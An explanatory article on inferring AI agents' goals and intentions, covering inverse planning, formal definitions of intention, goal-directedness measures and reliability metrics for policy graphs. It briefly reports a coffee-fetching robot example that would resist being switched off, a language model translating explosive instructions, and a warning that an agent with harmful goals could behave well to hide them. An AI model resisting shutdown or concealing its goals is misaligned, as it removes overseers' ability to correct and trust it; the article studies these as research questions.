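The cook that went left and then up has a 0.933 probability of wanting to serve. Suppose that in nine out of ten recorded games, its partner reaches the soup first and then blocks the pot until the end. The cook's intention value for serving is then at most 0.1. With a commitment threshold of 0.5, an observer using the policy graph won't attribute the intention to serve, while an observer using Bayes' rule will be fairly sure of it. The Bayesian probability is the one to use for inferring what the cook is trying to do, and the intention value is useful for predicting whether it will serve the soup.

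The inferred probability of a goal can also be lower than its intention value. When the pot is empty, a cook that wants to serve has to fill it first, so adding an onion doesn't help us tell the two goals apart. The probability that the cook wants to serve stays at 0.5, even if this cook always goes on to serve and has an intention value of 1.

The numbers become more similar if we define a goal by its outcome. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (Rosa, Honorio and colleagues, 2026) does this in a method for finding plans. The method samples possible trajectories and, among those that begin with the observed actions, calculates the weighted share that reaches the goal. This share is a probability of the goal given the actions, but like an intention value, it measures success.

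Unlike an intention value, P(goal | actions) also depends on which other goals the observer lists. Suppose we add a third goal, getting out of the partner's way, and treat all three as equally likely at the start. If the cook's two steps are as likely under this goal as under serving, the probability of serving falls from 0.933 to 0.48.

### Goals or planning errors?

Inverse planning assumes that we know roughly how the agent turns goals into actions. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018) that behaviour alone can't justify this assumption. Their argument runs as follows:

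1. At best, an observer can learn an agent's complete policy, meaning what it would do in every state.
2. The policy results from two hidden things: what the agent wants, and a planner that turns those wants into actions, perhaps badly.
3. Many different pairs of wants and planners produce exactly the same policy.
4. These pairs predict the same behaviour, so no amount of further observation can favour one over another.
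5. Preferring the simplest pair doesn't solve the problem, because some clearly wrong pairs are about as simple as any.

It follows that the observer needs some assumption about the agent's wants or its planning that doesn't come from its behaviour.

The Boltzmann formula illustrates the third premise. If we reverse the signs of both β and Q, their product stays the same, and so does every probability. A cook that wants to serve and plans well therefore behaves exactly like one that hates serving and reliably picks the worst action for its purposes. A third cook might behave the same way because it follows a fixed rule and wants nothing, and a fourth because it always wants to do whatever it is doing at that moment.

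The fifth premise is the most surprising, since we might expect simplicity to rule out such odd cases. It holds because any pair of wants and planner contains all the information needed to work out the policy. Describing a cook that wants nothing and follows that policy takes only a little more information, so this explanation can never be much more complicated than the simplest one. The true explanation, which includes all of an agent's particular biases, may well be more complicated.

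An older problem in inverse reinforcement learning is that many reward functions fit an agent's behaviour, even if we know that it plans perfectly. For example, if every outcome is worth the same, anything the agent does is optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann extend this problem to the case where we don't know the planner either.

One reply is that we can reasonably assume agents are roughly rational. That rules out the cook that always picks the worst action, and people seem to make a similar assumption about each other. But we may then mistake errors for goals. Suppose a cook goes left 87.5% of the time out of habit, whatever its goal. Going left is no evidence of what the goal is, but an observer who uses the ratio of 7 from the example will put the probability of serving at 0.875. If the cook goes left from the same spot three times while pursuing one goal, the observer's estimate rises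 to 343/344, or 0.997, even though the extra observations don't support it.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate found that even a slightly wrong model of how an agent chooses its actions can lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

Goals are harder to infer when they can change. In the maze experiments, the fixed-goal model treated a detour as noise, while the model that allowed changes could treat it as a new goal. If the goal can change at every step, any action can count as rational, as with the cook that always wants to do what it is doing.

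Another reply is that we can change the situation. If we move the dishes to the right and the cook still goes left, it is probably acting out of habit. Such experiments can separate explanations that predict different behaviour, and in practice that may settle most disputes. They don't refute the general argument, because its first premise is that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every state, including after the dishes have moved.

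Information from other sources can help more. A developer may know that the cook's training rewarded deliveries, or may be able to examine how its program chooses actions. An observer of an opaque agent has neither kind of information and must rely on assumptions about agents of that kind.

An observer who only needs to predict the cook does not have to determine what it really wants. All the pairs in the argument make the same predictions, so the observer can use whichever is most convenient. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues take a similar view when they attribute intentions on the basis of likely outcomes. But the difference between the pairs matters to anyone who wants to help the cook, because clearing a path to the serving tile helps a cook that wants to serve but works against one that hates serving and plans badly.

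## Intended outcomes and side effects

Suppose a walking robot with a low battery crosses a wet floor to reach its charger. It leaves footprints 99% of the time but charges only 90% of the time because the charger is sometimes faulty. Most people would say that the robot intends to charge but doesn't intend to leave footprints. Yet an observer who lists "leave footprints" as a desire will compute an intention value of 0.99 for it, higher than the value for charging. Inverse planning can't distinguish the two goals either if the robot would take the same steps for both.

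*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) notes that theories of intention allow for side effects. To tell whether an outcome is an aim or a side effect, we can ask whether the robot would still cross the floor if that outcome were going to happen anyway.

### Drawing the choice as a diagram

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses causal influence diagrams in which squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its utility, and circles, called chance nodes, for everything else. Utility is a number the agent tries to maximize on average. Most arrows show what causes what, but an arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

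The robot's diagram has a square for the choice between crossing and staying. One arrow runs from the square to a circle for whether the robot charges, and another runs from that circle to a diamond for the robot's utility. A third arrow runs from the square to a circle for footprints, which has no outgoing arrows. A circle for the battery level has an arrow to the square because the robot knows that level.

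*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proves that an agent can intend an outcome only if arrows lead from its decision, through that outcome, to its utility. The footprints aren't on such a path. But a path isn't enough to show intention. If the designers penalise the robot for dirty floors, an arrow will run from footprints to utility, but the robot still won't intend to leave footprints. To handle that case, we need the model's numerical values as well as its arrows.

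### Would the robot still cross?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define intention by comparing the agent's action, a, with alternatives. The agent intends to affect an outcome if that outcome belongs to a set O that meets two conditions:

1. Suppose someone fixed the outcomes in O exactly as a would have left them. Some alternative a′ would then be at least as good for the agent as a:

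   E[U | a] ≤ E[U | a′, with O fixed as a would have left it]

2. No smaller set within O meets the first condition.

E[U] is the agent's expected utility, given its own beliefs. Suppose the robot gains 10 points for charging, loses 1 point for crossing, and gets 0 points for footprints. Crossing then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 points.

| What we secure in advance | Value of crossing | Value of staying |
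|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 0 |
| Footprints | 8 | 0 |
| Charging, as often as crossing would achieve it | 8 | 9 |

Securing the footprints gives the robot no reason to stay, so it doesn't intend them. Securing the charge does give it a reason to stay, so it intends to charge. Securing both would also make staying better, but securing the charge is enough by itself, so the second condition excludes the footprints. The answer is the same if the robot loses 2 points when there are footprints. Crossing is then worth about 6, and staying on a floor with footprints is worth about −2.

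The definition uses sets because an agent may have several reasons for acting. If the trip also delivers a parcel, the agent might still go to deliver it even if the charge were guaranteed without the trip.

Whether an outcome is intended can also depend on which alternatives we consider. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a philanthropist who values schools and clinics equally and funds a programme that supports five schools and four clinics. Another programme would support two schools and five clinics. He would switch to it if someone else supported the five schools, but not if someone else supported the four clinics. He therefore intends to support only the schools if the alternative is the other programme, but both the schools and the clinics if the alternative is doing nothing. The second answer is more natural. The researchers let the modeller choose the alternatives and admit that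 people may disagree about the choice.

### Means to an end

The charger might instead be behind a door that opens when the robot presses a button. If someone had already opened the door, the robot could charge without pressing the button. It therefore intends to open the door, even though it values only the charge. In an example from Ward and colleagues, a robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, run the machine and, if necessary, resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it has finished.

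The definition works less well when the agent also values the means for its own sake. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a student who studies for good grades, which she values and which will also get her a job. Guaranteeing her the grades would also guarantee the job and remove her reason to study, whereas guaranteeing only the job would leave her studying for the grades. The definition therefore implies that she doesn't intend to get the job, which seems wrong. Ward and colleagues keep the condition about smaller sets, so their definition gives the same result. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner can avoid this result by adding a node for the sense of accomplishment that good grades bring.

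Adding or merging nodes can also change other answers. In one version of the trolley problem, someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a side track, where it hits a man and stops before reaching five others. If the model has separate nodes for hitting the man and for his death, the person intends to hit him but not to kill him, whereas if it has one node for both, the person intends his death. Similarly, if a modeller merged "crosses the floor" with "leaves footprints", the robot in the model would intend to leave footprints.

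### Failed attempts

Suppose the robot reaches the charger and finds it faulty. It has left footprints and drained its battery further. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner handle such failures by first identifying which outcome the agent intends to affect, then defining the intended result as the best one the agent considers possible. The robot therefore intended to charge, even though it failed. Likewise, a surgeon whose patient dies in a risky operation intended to affect whether the patient lived, but didn't intend the death.

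Ward and colleagues found a problem with this step. In their example, an algorithm recommends videos to maximize the time people spend watching. Its best result comes when a user falls asleep with the app running. The "best possible result" rule implies that the algorithm intends this outcome, even though it can't influence whether the user falls asleep.

Their own definition considers each outcome in particular settings, where a setting specifies everything left to chance, such as whether the charger works. Let π be the agent's policy and π′ an alternative. The agent intends the outcomes in a set Y if

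E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with Y fixed as π would have left it, in the chosen settings]

and if no smaller set of outcomes or settings would be enough. A user who has fallen asleep would keep the app running whatever the algorithm recommended, so fixing that outcome makes no difference and the definition excludes it. With a faulty charger, the robot fails to charge whether it crosses or stays, so it doesn't intend to end up without a charge. It does intend to charge in the settings where the charger works, and it crossed because it thought it might be in one of them.

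### Testing the definition on trained agents

These definitions depend on what the agent believes and values, which an observer of an opaque agent can't see. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, in which the observer intervenes to secure an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that this version is equivalent to the original definitions if the agent does what is best under every intervention and departs from some baseline, such as staying put, only when it gains by doing so. Real agents meet these conditions at best approximately.

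Ward and colleagues apply the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level to collect a coin. In the standard version, the coin is always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of an agent trained on this version, the agent still carried on to the end of the level. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in varied places stopped heading for the end when a coin was in front of it, so by this test it intended to get the coin. They didn't check every combination of outcomes because doing so would have been impractical.

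They also tried the test on the language model GPT-4. A user who feared they were having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Under the test, this change means that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user to seek help. But the researchers report single conversations and don't count how often the model responds this way.

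The test can mislead when an intervention meant to guarantee one outcome also changes what the model knows. In one conversation, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The added sentence named the explosive, which probably alerted GPT-4 to what it was translating. Taken literally, though, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user.

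A follow-up paper, *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024), used multiple-choice questions to measure consistency. In one, a user has a headache and the model can suggest a painkiller. The model then gets the same question with the added information that the user has already taken one. It gets a point for intending to help if it picks a helpful option the first time and a different helpful one the second time. The largest models from several companies came close to a perfect score. GPT-4 wrote the questions and was also one of the models tested, which the researchers acknowledge is circular.

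Another set of questions tested whether models intended to use unethical means, such as spreading rumours about a boss to get the boss's job. A model counted as intending this if it chose to spread rumours when the boss's job was the only suitable one, but chose a neutral option when other suitable jobs were available. No model consistently showed this pattern. Two Llama chat models usually chose the unethical option in both cases, so they didn't count as intending it, though this doesn't make them much safer.

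In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment much like this test, although they don't present it as one. The language model GPT-OSS-20B had to cross a grid with a locked door in the way. It picked up the key in all 100 runs. With the door removed, it did so in only 17% of runs, which suggests that it usually took the key to get through the door. But without the door, 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key, so the key seems to have attracted it even when the key was useless.

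### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

The tests so far ask whether an agent intends an outcome. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead measure how well a supposed goal predicts what the agent does. Their measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG), works as follows:

1. Write the supposed goal as a utility function.
2. For each level of success at that goal, find the policy that achieves it while otherwise being as random as possible. These policies follow the Boltzmann formula, with a different β for each level.
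3. Choose the β that best predicts the agent's actions.
4. Subtract the score of a prediction that treats all n available actions as equally likely.

For a single decision, this gives

MEG = max over β of E[log P_β(a|s) − log(1/n)]

In the main example of "Measuring Goal-Directedness", a mouse sees which side has the cheese and can go left or right. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction of its choice has an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss. The difference, 0.19, is its maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. So does one that always avoids it, because MEG counts seeking and avoiding an outcome equally. An agent that can't affect an outcome scores 0 for that outcome.

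The robot example shows when the formula can separate a goal from a side effect. Suppose the floor is always wet and the robot crosses it only when its battery is low.

| Record | MEG for charging when low | MEG for leaving footprints |
|---|---|---|
| The battery is always low | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| The battery is low half the time | 0.35 | 0 |

In the first record, both goals predict every crossing. In the second, the charging goal still does, but its average score is halved because it leaves out the drawback of crossing, so a robot with a full battery would have no reason to prefer either action. A robot that wanted to leave footprints would have as much reason to cross with a full battery as with a low one, so that goal predicts no better than chance.

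MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which wind can blow the agent towards a cliff. As they made the agent's actions more random, MEG fell towards zero. MEG for the true goal also fell when they enlarged the target area, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it.

A low score may also mean that an agent lacks the ability to reach its goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare an agent's result with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully:

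goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result within its abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, and the model's measuring skills should allow 18 cm. If it builds a 17 cm tower, its goal-directedness score is 2/3, because it gained 2 of the 3 cm available above the random average. The researchers estimated the abilities of eight models from subtasks, such as measuring one block, with 30 runs per task. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only part of a larger task.

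*Towards Responsible AI* defines an agent's "agency" over an outcome as the difference between the highest and lowest probability the agent could have given that outcome. The robot's agency over leaving footprints is 0.99, since it could have stayed put. The footprints were therefore avoidable, but this doesn't show that the robot wanted to leave them.

### What a passive record can't show

The tests above depend on what would have happened otherwise, and a policy graph can't show this for actions the agent never took. MacDermott and colleagues say MEG can't be computed from observations alone either, because the observer has to try out other policies in the environment.

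Some records come close to an experiment. If a robot stays put when its battery is full, the full charge seems to be the reason. The same record could also arise if the battery is full only at night, when a timer keeps the robot still. An observer with access to the robot could tell these explanations apart by charging it by hand at random times.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show how serious the problem can be with the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. The observer has a record of how patients fare under each treatment. Two causal models fit this record exactly, but they make different predictions if every patient also takes a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Under the first model, treatment A then succeeds in 80% of cases and treatment B in 20%. Under the second, A succeeds in 40% and B in 80%. The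 AI will choose A if it has learned the first model and B if it has learned the second, and the observer cannot tell from the record which it has learned. Bellot and colleagues also prove that a record can sometimes rule out a choice, especially if the new situation was already common in it.

Interventions can reveal much more. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that respond nearly optimally to every local change in their environment. For almost all causal influence diagrams that satisfy certain conditions, such an agent's responses determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects its utility. But few observers could make every such change, and few agents would respond nearly optimally to all of them.

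### Can a machine intend anything?

Ward and colleagues acknowledge that there is no generally accepted theory of intention for AI agents. Rajcic and Søgaard go further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a high score shows only that a formal model fits a system. A mouse that runs to some cheese might want that piece, any cheese or an end to its hunger, and these goals may all predict the same run.

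They also object that the usual diagrams treat an agent as acting alone. If one mouse sees another turn away from the cheese, the first mouse has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Modelling each agent's guesses about the other quickly requires too much computation. The objection also applies to the two cooks in Overcooked, since a diagram of one cook has to treat its partner as part of the kitchen.

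A common justification for attributing goals to AI agents comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. On this view, "the robot intends to charge" is justified if it correctly predicts that the robot will stay put when its battery is full. Whether the robot has anything like a human intention is a separate question. MacDermott and colleagues built their measure on Dennett's idea. Others use mental terms in a similarly limited way. For example, *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses "belief" and "preference" to describe measured behaviour and internal representations.

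This reply is convincing only if the predictions hold in new situations. In CoinRun's standard levels, "it wants the coin" predicted the agent's behaviour as well as "it wants to reach the end". The first description proved wrong only when researchers moved the coin. Arghal and colleagues add that a system with harmful goals could behave well whenever that served those goals, so they recommend examining its internal representations too.

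Which definition of intent is useful also depends on the purpose. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers a legal definition by the philosopher Antony Duff, under which someone intends a result if they want it, believe their action might bring it about and act because of that belief. This doesn't require planning, so an agent trained by reward might qualify, although the paper concedes that this may stretch the meaning of "belief". The law also recognises indirect intent, which covers side effects that are almost certain. For example, someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance indirectly intends to kill the passengers. By that standard, the robot intends to leave footprints. This standard may be right for deciding who is responsible for the damage, but it would be a poor way to predict where the robot will go once its battery is full.

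## Measures of reliability and coverage

Explanations are only useful if they are mostly true and account for enough of what the agent does, however an observer defines intention. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues propose two groups of measures for policy graphs. The first needs no list of goals, so an observer can use it before proposing any desires. The second uses intention values to estimate how often the graph can offer an explanation and how often that explanation is right.

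### Entropy

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. In a policy graph, the action entropy of a state measures how uncertain the agent's next action is:

H_a(s) = −Σ P(a|s) × log₂ P(a|s)

Next-state entropy measures how much uncertainty about the next state remains once we know the action:

H_w(s) = −Σ P(a|s) × Σ P(s'|s,a) × log₂ P(s'|s,a)

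The two sum to the state's total entropy, H(s). The observer scores a whole graph by averaging over its states, weighting each by P(s).

The cook in the earlier table holds a dish in front of finished soup. It interacts with probability 0.80, steps right with 0.15 and stays put with 0.05, so its action entropy is 0.88 bits. Only interacting has an uncertain result, which adds 0.23 bits of next-state entropy, for a total of 1.11 bits. A cook that chose each of the six actions with equal probability would have an action entropy of 2.58 bits.

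If every state in the graph had an entropy of 0, we could predict from the state exactly what the agent does and what happens next. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues call such a graph perfect and its explanations entirely reliable. But a lack of data can produce the same score. A state that occurs once in the record has an entropy of 0 even if the agent acts at random, because the observer has seen only one action and one result. With enough predicates, almost every state would occur only once, and the graph would look perfect but be useless for predicting anything new.

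Adding a predicate lowers the average action entropy on the same recordings if the predicate separates moments when the agent acted differently, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Next-state entropy usually rises, because the agent could end up in more states. Choosing the description with the lowest action entropy therefore leads to the most detailed one, while choosing by lowest next-state entropy tends to lead to the least detailed.

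### The traffic light

Adding the two together doesn't solve the problem, as the earlier traffic light example shows (50% yellow, 45% red, 5% green). If the observer can use only one predicate, "the light is green" is the better choice, because it preserves the agent's one rewarded decision, going up on green.

| Description | Action entropy | Next-state entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The light is green" | 1.15 | 0.29 | 1.44 |
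| "The light is red" | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.95 |
| No predicate | 1.44 | 0 | 1.44 |

The better description has the higher, and therefore worse, action entropy. It merges red with yellow, which are common, so the agent's harmless variety of actions on red makes its behaviour uncertain 95% of the time. The worse description merges green with yellow, but green is so rare that this barely affects the average. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues report action entropies of 0.89 for the better description and 0.71 for the worse one, instead of 1.15 and 0.95. The order is the same, so their argument holds. Their 0.71 equals the contribution of red alone, so they may have left out the state that yellow and green share.

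Total entropy ranks "the light is green" above "the light is red", but it gives the same score to a description that doesn't mention the light.

Liu and colleagues leave out the weights, so every state counts equally. This ranks the two descriptions correctly here, with 0.61 bits for the better one and 1.01 for the worse. The drawback is that a state seen once counts as much as one seen a thousand times.

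Liu and colleagues also use entropy to find critical states, where the agent's choice of action matters. Their program, CAPS, highlights the 10% of clusters with the lowest average entropy. This rule would fail at the traffic light, because the agent's action entropy is 0 on yellow, where its choice doesn't matter, and 1.58 bits on red, where one of the four actions brings a penalty.

Another measure is the average log-probability that the graph assigns to the agent's recorded steps. Domènech i Vila and colleagues found that their simplest description of the kitchen scored best, because a simpler description leaves less to predict. The measure is therefore unsuitable for choosing between descriptions of different sizes.

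### The reward gap

An observer with access to the environment can let a surrogate agent act by the policy graph and compare its score with the original's:

ΔR = E[total reward of the original] − E[total reward of the surrogate]

Both expectations are for episodes of the same length. Suppose going up on green at the traffic light earns 1 point. Over 100 steps, the original agent and a surrogate that uses "the light is green" both earn 5 points on average. A surrogate that uses "the light is red" goes up on only one green light in eleven and earns about 0.45 points. The gaps are 0 and 4.55, so this measure identifies the better description.

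A gap near 0 between the scores of the original agent and its surrogate suggests that the description keeps whatever the agent needs to earn its score, but it doesn't show that the two agents behave alike. In the pole-balancing task Cartpole, Domènech i Vila and colleagues report success rates of 78.65% for the original agent and 78.16% for its surrogate. Yet the correlation between the two agents was 0.55 for pole movement and only 0.26 for average cart movement. An explanation of why the agent moved the cart to the left could therefore be wrong even though the scores almost match.

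A negative gap means that the surrogate did better than the original. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues treat this as a warning that the graph has captured a different policy. Their results table, however, reverses the sign in the formula. It lists −107.99 for the surrogate of a cook whose team averaged 107.99 points, which means that the surrogate earned nothing.

Calculating the reward gap also requires a score and an environment in which to run the surrogate, so an observer who has only recordings of an opaque agent can't do it.

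### Coverage and expected intention

None of these measures shows whether the observer has identified the agent's goals. For that, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use the states in which the intention value reaches the commitment threshold C. Let S(I_d) be the set of states where I_d(s) ≥ C. Coverage is the share of time the agent spends in them:

coverage = Σ P(s), summing over the states in S(I_d)

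Expected intention is the average intention value over the same states:

expected intention = Σ I_d(s) × P(s) / coverage

Coverage is used to estimate interpretability, because the observer can answer "why" only where there is an intention to cite. Expected intention is used to estimate reliability, and is described as the probability that the agent will fulfil an intention once the observer has attributed it. The same two formulas score all the desires together when applied to the highest intention value in each state.

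Suppose a cook divides its time among four situations:

| Situation | Share of time | Intention value for serving |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying soup | 10% | 0.95 |
| Waiting by the pot with a dish | 20% | 0.70 |
| Fetching a dish | 30% | 0.55 |
| Anything else | 40% | 0.20 |

With C = 0.5, the first three situations count. Coverage is 60%, and expected intention is (0.095 + 0.14 + 0.165) / 0.6 = 0.67. Changing the threshold gives other pairs of scores:

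| C | Coverage | Expected intention |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 30% | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.95 |

Plotting these pairs gives a curve. Raising C removes the states with the lowest values, so coverage falls or stays the same while the average of the remaining values rises or stays the same. Every agent shows this trade-off because it follows from the arithmetic. The curves are useful for comparing descriptions of the states. If one description gives a higher expected intention than another at the same coverage, it is better by these measures.

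Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues compare their plot to a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a standard way to judge a classifier, and use the area under their own curve as an overall score. The resemblance is only partial, because a ROC curve compares a classifier's decisions with known correct answers, while both axes of this plot come from the policy graph.

### The case for an adjustable threshold

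Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues argue that perfect scores on both measures are probably out of reach in real settings. With a low threshold and enough desires, an observer could explain everything but would often be wrong. Even with a high threshold, a perfectly rational agent would sometimes fail because of events it couldn't control. They conclude that the person who receives the explanation should be able to see the trade-off and choose a threshold, rather than everyone using the same one. An accident investigator might want only explanations that are very likely to be true, while someone playing alongside an AI cook might prefer a rough guess at every moment.

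The measures also help the observer improve the graph. If no threshold gives reasonable scores on both measures, the proposed desires probably don't fit the agent. The observer can then plot the intention values over a recording to look for problems. A long stretch with no attributed intention suggests that a desire is missing or that the agent had nothing useful to do. A stretch where an intention value is high but the desire isn't fulfilled may mean that two intentions conflict, that the agent is behaving irrationally, or that the description merges situations in which the agent behaves differently.

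This is a good argument for showing people both numbers. But someone who chooses a threshold of 0.9 will expect to be right about nine times out of ten, and they may not be, for several reasons.

### High scores for random agents

Expected intention is an average of values that are all at least C, so it can never be lower than C. With C = 0.5, a score of 0.5 is the worst possible result. With C = 0.9, any agent with at least one attributed intention scores 0.9 or more. One way to allow for this is to calculate how much of the available range the agent has covered:

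(expected intention − C) / (1 − C)

The cook's score of 0.67 at C = 0.5 then becomes 0.33.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues found that even a cook that chooses its actions at random can have a high expected intention, which they call "apparently high reliability". This happens because expected intention is calculated only over the few states in which random moves are likely to fulfil a desire. In one kitchen, the random cook spent less than 0.1% of its time in such states, so its low coverage revealed the problem. Expected intention should therefore always be reported together with coverage.

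If no state reaches the threshold, expected intention is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Montese and colleagues report it as 0 for a car that never showed an intention to stop at a stop sign at night. A reader could take this to mean that the explanations were always wrong, when there were no explanations to evaluate.

Coverage doesn't always reveal that an agent acts randomly either. If an agent can always try again, its exact intention value is 1 in every state, so a random cook in such a graph would score 100% on both measures. The random cook's low coverage in the experiments must therefore come from something else, such as dead ends in the graph or the cut-off in the algorithm.

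The traffic light example has the same problem. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues expect the intention measures to favour the better description. But if the desire is to go up when the light may be green, both descriptions give an exact intention value of 1 everywhere, because another green light always comes eventually. With a deadline of one action and C = 0.5, the results differ. "The light is green" has a coverage of 5% and an expected intention of 1, while "the light is red" has no coverage.

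### Adding easy desires

The combined score uses the highest intention value in each state, so adding a desire can never reduce coverage. This makes it easy to get a high score with desires that explain very little. If an observer proposed that a cook wants to "do something", and counted every action in every state as fulfilling that desire, coverage and expected intention would both be 100%.

Real desires can come close to this. In the driving study, the car fulfils the desire to keep to its lane by going straight, accelerating or braking while properly aligned in the lane. Cars do this most of the time, so this desire accounts for most of the study's coverage.

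Opposite desires have a similar effect. Montese and colleagues include a desire to brake or stop near a stop sign and another to do anything else there. In any state near a stop sign, the probabilities of these two responses add to 1, so at least one is 0.5 or higher. With C = 0.5, the car therefore always has an attributed intention in these states, even if it decides by tossing a coin. Tracking both desires separately makes sense, but the combined score should not count both.

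Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues write that adding desires has no drawback, because it makes more behaviour interpretable without affecting reliability. This is true of each desire's own score, but the combined score can fall. For example, if the first desires cover 30% of the agent's time with an expected intention of 0.9, and a new desire covers another 50% with an expected intention of 0.55, combined coverage rises to 80% but combined expected intention falls to 0.68.

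The combined score can also overstate the reliability of the explanations people receive. If a state has intention values of 0.95 and 0.55, the combined score counts only the 0.95, but the answer to "What do you intend to do?" lists both intentions, whose values average 0.75.

A random agent is a useful baseline. If its coverage for a desire is nearly as high as the trained agent's, the desire is too easy to be very informative.

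### Errors in the graph

Both measures also rely on the probabilities in the policy graph. Expected intention is the graph's average prediction of success, and the formula does not compare this prediction with what the agent did.

An invented example shows how large the difference can be. In 100 recorded games, a cook waits with soup beside a corridor. In half the games the corridor is clear, and the cook waits one step, then moves to the serving tile and serves. In the other half the cook's partner blocks the corridor, and the cook waits for 20 steps until the game ends. The predicates don't include the partner's position, so the waiting in both cases belongs to the same state.

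The record contains 50 moves from this state to the serving tile and 950 steps on which the cook kept waiting. (The last step of each blocked game has no next state, so the observer leaves it out.) In the graph, the cook therefore has a 5% chance of getting through at each step, with no limit on the number of attempts, so the intention value is 1 and expected intention is 100%. The true figure is 50% by game, because the cook served in only half of the games, or 5% by visit, because only 50 of its 1,050 visits to the waiting state led to a delivery.

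The observer could find this error by counting again in the same recordings. Errors that come from small samples are harder to detect. Suppose an agent has one chance to fulfil a desire in each of many states and takes it 40% of the time. With C = 0.5, the observer should never attribute the intention. But if the record contains five visits to each state, the agent will by chance have fulfilled the desire at least three times in about 32% of the states. The observer will attribute the intention in these states, with an expected intention of 0.66, although the agent will still fulfil the desire on only 40% of new visits.

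Montese and colleagues chose the best-scoring of several descriptions for the driving data. This adds to the problem, because that description's score may be partly due to luck.

### Testing on new episodes

The remedy is to test the graph's predictions on episodes that the observer didn't use to build it:

1. Build the graph from one set of recordings. Fix the predicates, the desires, the threshold and a deadline.
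2. Record new episodes and look up the intention value at each step.
3. Whenever a value reaches C, note the attributed intention and its stated probability.
4. Check whether the agent fulfils the desire before the deadline.
5. Group the attributions by stated probability and compare each group with the results. Of the intentions with values around 0.8, the agent should fulfil about 80%.

If the cook waits for ten steps, the wait produces ten attributions with the same outcome, so the observer should count it once or calculate the uncertainty by episode. The observer should also count states that aren't in the graph as unexplained. If an episode ends before the deadline, the observer can't tell whether the agent would have succeeded.

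Accurate averages are not enough either. If agents fulfil 60% of desires overall, a graph that gives a value of 0.6 to every state will pass the comparison in step 5 but won't help anyone tell one state from another. The Brier score, a standard measure for probability forecasts, takes this into account:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the agent fulfils the desire and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. The graph that always gives 0.6 scores 0.24. A graph that gave 0.9 in half of the cases and 0.3 in the rest, with both probabilities correct, would score 0.15. The observer should include values below C in the score, since wrongly giving a desire a low probability is also an error.

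No published study of policy graphs with intentions appears to have done this test. Montese and colleagues calculated their measures from the same 830 driving scenes they used to build the graph. They describe the expected intention as the share of cases in which the car fulfilled the desire, and discuss what may have happened in the remaining cases. But the expected intention is a prediction from the graph, so the remaining share may not match the number of real failures.

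Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues plotted one cook's intention values over a single run. The cook usually fulfilled its intentions once the values were high enough, but near the end it stood by the serving tile with soup and never served it. They read the plot by eye and didn't count fulfilled intentions across many runs.

Domènech i Vila and colleagues ran their surrogates on 500 fixed random seeds and recorded rewards, soups served and how often the surrogates reached unknown states. Liu and colleagues simulated about 2,000 steps per environment and measured how often the agent took the action the graph predicted. A graph that predicts the next action well can still be wrong about where ten actions will lead.

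Papers on goal inference report reliability better. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) reports how often a model's top guess at an agent's goal is correct, both on ordinary test data and for agents that were not in the training data. After seeing half of an agent's path, its most accurate model was right 36% of the time in both tests. After 90% of the path, it was right 59% of the time on the ordinary test and 60% for new agents. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) compares inferred goal probabilities with the true ones over 200 random splits of its data into training, validation and test sets.

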